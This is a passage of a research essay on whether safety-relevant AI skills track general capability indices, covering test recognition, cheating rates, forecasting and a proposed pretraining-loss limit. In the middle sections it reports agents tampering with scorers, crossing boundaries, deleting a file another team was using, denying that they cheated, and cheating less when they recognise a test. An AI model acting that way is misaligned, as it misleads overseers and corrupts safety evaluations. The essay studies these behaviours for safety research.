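None of these values differs significantly from zero, and six or eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The result for 36 configurations is more informative, though five of the Qwen 3 models appear twice, with and without written reasoning. This result makes a strong general rise with size unlikely, at least up to 14 billion parameters, but it doesn't cover the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

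Nayan and colleagues got a different result when they asked models directly to label 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than their base versions, and the largest gain, for Gemma 2 9B, was more than a hundredfold increase in parameters would predict. Each tuned model has the same size and pretraining as its base version, so neither can explain the difference. The tuned models may be better at recognising tests, or only better at following the instruction to label a transcript.

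Much of what the models recognised was the prompt's format. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that pair both benchmark-style and casual wording with each context, so that wording no longer reveals the context. The tuned version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.51, down from 0.68, and the highest score of any model was 0.62, from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

They then correlated six measures related to test recognition across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. For example, recognising transcripts correlated at −0.18 with recognising the context when format gave no help. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.18. The data therefore can't exclude a weak positive relation, but they count against a single ability that strongly governs both tests. An index that predicts a model's score on one test may not predict its score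 on the other.

The only significant correlation, −0.79, showed that models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers to harmful requests less when the requests were framed differently, for example as hypothetical. The correlation was still −0.77 after controlling for the logarithm of parameter count, so size doesn't explain it, and it was −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. The quality of the tuning could still explain it, because better tuning may make a model both label transcripts more accurately and refuse harmful requests more consistently. To test this, researchers would need to control for a capability index that excludes both tests, using the residual procedure described earlier.

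### Cheating, and the difference between ability and tendency

The distinction between ability (what a model can do) and tendency (how often it does it) matters most for cheating, because finding a shortcut takes some skill, but a model with that skill may not use it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

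| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences in capability are unlikely to explain rates this far apart. Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs, but it is broadly comparable in capability to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest models a few months earlier. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model scored 71.0% on a software engineering benchmark, against 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0% for Fable 5.1. On long tasks in a computer terminal, it scored 38.0%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% but well below Fable 5.1's 57.9%.

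The 20 models on the tracker would probably still show a negative correlation between capability and cheating, because the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the strongest models. But models from the same company share much of their training, so these seven provide far fewer than seven independent observations. Newer models also cheat less than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and the Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Greater capability might have caused these drops, or the companies might have trained against cheating. The intervals are also wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

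The UK's AI Security Institute found much smaller differences among five models from the same two companies. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026, in Chinese) reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, so there is no clear trend across these successive versions. The institute attributes cheating largely to training methods, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. This is evidence of dishonesty, or at least of false reports, in very capable models, but five models are too few to show how it changes with scale.

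Varying the instructions given to models separates tendency from ability more directly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% without any warning to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Each model's skills were the same throughout, so the change must be in how it used them. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and instructions against cheating made four models cheat more often.

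In the same experiment's runs without a warning, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. If a capability index counts every pass as a success, a model that cheats more will appear more capable, which creates a positive correlation between cheating and measured capability. Capability can also lower the cheating rate, because a strong model can finish more tasks legitimately and so has fewer occasions to cheat, even if it is just as willing to cheat when stuck. To compare how willing models are to cheat, researchers would need tasks that are equally hard for each model, or that no model can complete without a shortcut.

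A model's measured cheating rate can also fall when it recognises a test. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, based on a few days' work, peralice (2026) ran models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a different task, a programming problem with flawed scoring and no obvious temptation.

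Fable 5.2's cheating rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, about 10% on peralice's whole benchmark and 34% on the one task without the added line. A correlation between cheating and general capability would therefore depend heavily on which scenarios are used. If newer models also recognise artificial scenarios more often, cheating in these tests could fall as the capability index rises, even if cheating in ordinary use stays the same.

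## Whether a skill will keep tracking general capability

A developer planning safeguards needs to predict what models that don't exist yet will be able to do. For example, if its next model will probably reach 160 on the ECI, the developer may need to know how well that model will distinguish a test from real use. A developer who uses a past correlation to predict this can easily confuse three claims. The weakest is that the skill has tracked the index among existing models. A stronger claim is that the index will predict the skill in the next model. The strongest is that raising general capability will raise the skill. Forecasts can succeed for years even if this causal claim is false, but they become unreliable when developers change how they train models.

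### Prediction without causation

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let *P* be the amount of pretraining a model gets and *R* the amount of reinforcement learning, in arbitrary units. Both raise the index, but only reinforcement learning improves the skill:

index = *P* + *R*

skill = 3*R*

There is no general ability in this model. As long as every developer uses two units of pretraining for each unit of reinforcement learning, the index and the skill both equal 3*R*. Their correlation is 1, and the index perfectly predicts each new AI model's skill. The table shows three ways of raising the index by nine points.

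| What the developer adds | Rise in index | Forecast rise in skill | Actual rise in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units of pretraining, 3 of reinforcement learning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 units of pretraining | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 units of reinforcement learning | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The forecast is right only when the developer keeps the usual mix. More generally, if the index is *aP* + *bR* and the skill is *cP* + *dR*, the old relation holds for every mix only when *c*/*a* equals *d*/*b*, meaning that both inputs improve the skill by the same amount per point gained on the index. The single-ability explanation implies this equality, because both inputs affect the skill only through general ability. With separate abilities, the ratios would be equal only by coincidence.

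### Forecasts that have worked

Forecasts of one skill from others have a good record while training methods stay similar. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to training compute, and fitting one requires models trained in the same way at several sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used benchmark scores in place of compute, which let them combine 77 base models from 21 families. They summarised each model's scores on eight benchmarks in three numbers, *S*, which accounted for about 97% of the variation. Two equations connect these numbers to compute, *C*, and to the score on a new task:

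*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*

log(score / (1 − score)) = *β* · *S* + *α*

The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. *β* and *α* are the same for all models. The second equation describes the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words, an ability that earlier researchers had thought appeared suddenly at a certain size. The predictions were accurate, and much more accurate than predictions from compute alone.

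Ruan and colleagues also forecast how well models would perform as agents. On two benchmarks of agentic tasks, they held out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and accurately predicted their results from models that scored over ten points lower. But this test covered only a handful of models. Programming had a large weight in the fitted equation, and Ruan and colleagues describe it as driving agent performance. A regression weight can't show that, because programming may have improved alongside whatever makes a model a good agent.

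"Observational Scaling Laws" published its forecasting formulas in May 2024 and, in its most convincing test, scored them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for supposedly sudden abilities still held. However, the test covered only four months, during which most developers trained models in much the same way, and it ended the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

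Like the predictions of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, these successes are consistent with either explanation, because *S* could measure shared inputs instead of shared abilities. They therefore support the predictive claim much more than the causal one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested which relations between pretraining compute and scores stay stable over time. For each of the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted this boundary to the models from one period and checked it against those from the next, about 98% of which should score at or below it if the relation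 is stable.

For BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. Too many newer models exceeded the boundary on the hardest level of MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Both shifts were clearest between the first two periods.

The stability is less impressive than it sounds, because a boundary that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The tests also covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so they don't show whether a boundary would hold for larger models.

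The pattern across benchmarks fits the invented model well. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little. They score far below it on MATH and IFEval, so post-training matters a great deal. The relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores therefore shifted most for skills that depend heavily on another input.

### What can break the relation

A skill can pull ahead of the index if developers train models for it, and fall behind if they neglect it. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, a forecast based on the other measures would have been too high for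 WeirdML V2, even though they all involve some of the same abilities.

Withholding training data can also make a forecast too high. For example, Moonshot's filtering of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro would make a forecast of the model's hacking skill too high. The causal claim could still be true, because general capability might improve hacking while the missing data partly offset the improvement.

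A new training method can change how many skills relate to general capability at once if it improves some skills much more than others. This may be why Krakauer found weaker correlations after reasoning models arrived, though that finding rests on only four models. Companies can also adopt the same method at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's best models began gaining ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The post suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both changes.

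The data are sparse, but the difference in timing can help test whether the method improves a particular skill. If it does, progress on that skill should speed up in 2024 for OpenAI's models and more than a year later for Anthropic's. If progress instead sped up at both companies in the same year, something else probably caused it.

A relation can also appear to break because a benchmark has a ceiling. The benchmark in the earlier ECI example has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's ECI from 150 to 160 adds 23 percentage points to its expected score, but raising it from 160 to 170 adds only 4. Someone who fitted a straight line to the weaker models would conclude that the skill had stopped tracking the index, although the S-shaped relation had not changed.

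Skills with many steps can show the opposite pattern. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A plan to deceive a company's staff over several weeks could have this structure. Ruan and colleagues predicted such steep rises from models that scored only slightly above chance. But when every model scores zero, the results don't show where the rise will begin, so researchers would do better to measure the individual steps.

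Finally, if developers train for the benchmarks in an index, the index can rise without a matching improvement in the skills those benchmarks represent. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts would be too high if such a gap grew as developers optimised for the tests, but not if it stayed constant, because the fitted relation would already include it.

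### The acceleration in pretraining during 2026

OpenAI's recent figures suggest that the mix of inputs has already changed. They give each base model's log-perplexity, which is its average loss when predicting text:

log-perplexity = −average of log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower value. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

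METR, which produced the task-length benchmark described earlier, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

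At the new rate, log-perplexity falls by 0.13 in ten months, which would have taken almost six years at the old rate. A release-date trend fitted through 2025 would therefore badly underestimate the pretraining progress of late-2026 models, and this error would make the residuals of even unrelated skills correlate.

The slope between a skill and the index may have changed too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In the invented model, a developer that adds only reinforcement learning gains three points of skill for each index point. If it then adds pretraining and reinforcement learning in equal amounts, it gains one and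 a half, so a forecast fitted to the first period would predict twice the actual improvement.

Part of the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that newer models do better on it because developers now train more heavily on code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that using code, web text or other material made little difference to an analysis of open models. This makes the concern less serious, but the analysis didn't include OpenAI's models.

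How long the acceleration lasts may also depend on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration may be temporary catching up. If AI systems are instead speeding up pretraining research, the acceleration may continue. The figures for past models can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

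According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. The scales might partly explain the difference, since a curved relation between loss and an index could turn a bend in one into a straight line in the other. But Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite roughly the same pretraining loss, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. No such curve can explain that gap. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

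### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for common limits. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence, no matter how much of the development process AI has automated. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

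This uncertainty is the best argument for a general limit. A limit on loss can apply to capabilities that nobody has anticipated, which tests for particular dangers can't cover. It also accounts for better training methods, which a limit on compute alone would not. But a company would not know which dangers a given limit prevents. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

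Pachocki's one forecast about scheming is that models will become more aware of evaluation and training as loss falls. Another entry in METR's *Notes*, from November 2026, reports that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests for the entry. The trend is consistent with Pachocki's forecast, but recent models also differ from older ones in their reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that lower loss caused the improvement or that limiting loss would stop it.

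Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure, and that a limit would encourage them to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

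A company could game a limit on pre-training perplexity with a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing Z but could otherwise be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect auditors to catch anything so obvious. They are more concerned about unclear cases, such as a company that changes its training objective or how it divides text into tokens for reasons that might be legitimate.

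Comparing companies' models by loss per token is difficult even without bad faith. If two models have the same average loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses an average of 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. The second model looks better, although both predict words equally well. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely remove this difference, and OpenAI researchers replied that an adjustment would be easy.

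The main disagreement is about how much progress would still be possible under a limit. Ivanov estimated this by fitting a regression to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression predicts a model's ECI from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. With log-perplexity held fixed, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly trend among the best open models. Ivanov concludes that, if the result applies to closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

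This estimate uses a predictive relation to answer a causal question. The 19 models came from companies that were free to improve pretraining. If pretraining were limited, those companies could move staff and compute into reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. But post-training might run out of improvements without better base models. Ivanov acknowledges that the trend may not carry over to such conditions.

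Larsen and colleagues also think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They worry that companies would accumulate better pretraining methods without using them, then advance rapidly if the limit ended. They still favour the proposal because a partial slowdown would provide more time and companies could add other limits later.

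That is a reasonable argument that the limit would slow general progress, but a much weaker argument that it would limit any particular skill. In the invented model, the skill rose by one point for each index point under the usual mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it would rise by three if pretraining were frozen while reinforcement learning continued. A skill that depended mostly on reinforcement learning could therefore reach a dangerous level at a lower index value than past models suggest.

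### How to test a forecast

To test whether the index will keep predicting a skill, a research group can publish its forecast before the next models come out. The forecast should specify the skill test, the version of the index, the formula, the width of the error band and a rule for which releases count. Otherwise the group could adjust the formula after each unexpected result, or dismiss a model that doesn't fit as a special case.

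For a straight-line relation on a suitable scale, the standard band for one new model is

forecast ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

Here *s* is the typical distance of past models from the line, *n* is their number, *x* is the new model's index value and *x̄* is the past average. The multiplier *t* sets the confidence level. With twenty past models whose index values have a standard deviation of 15, and an *s* of 6 points of skill, the 95% band is about ±13 points for a new model with an average index value and ±14 for one 30 points above the average. The band widens so little because the formula assumes the same line still holds. It allows for chance and for errors in estimating the line, but not for a change in training methods.

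The group should also publish a rival forecast based on release date alone. If it does as well, the index adds nothing to the prediction. When the new models arrive, the group should check how many results fall outside the forecast band and in which direction. With ten independent models, three or more would fall outside a correct 95% band only about 1% of the time. Models from one developer tend to miss together, so they should count as fewer independent tests. For a skill relevant to scheming, results above the band are more serious than results below it, because the developer would have prepared for a weaker model. Estimating an upper boundary, as Zhang and colleagues did, addresses this risk more directly than predicting the average.

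The releases should include specialised models as well as general ones, such as a model trained heavily for programming, one trained on filtered data, and one that combines an old base model with much more reinforcement learning. General releases mostly test whether the relation holds while the mix of inputs stays the same, so specialised releases, which change the mix, come closer to testing the causal claim. If the forecasts succeed only for general releases, a developer can keep using the index for those but should test the skill directly whenever it changes how it trains a model.
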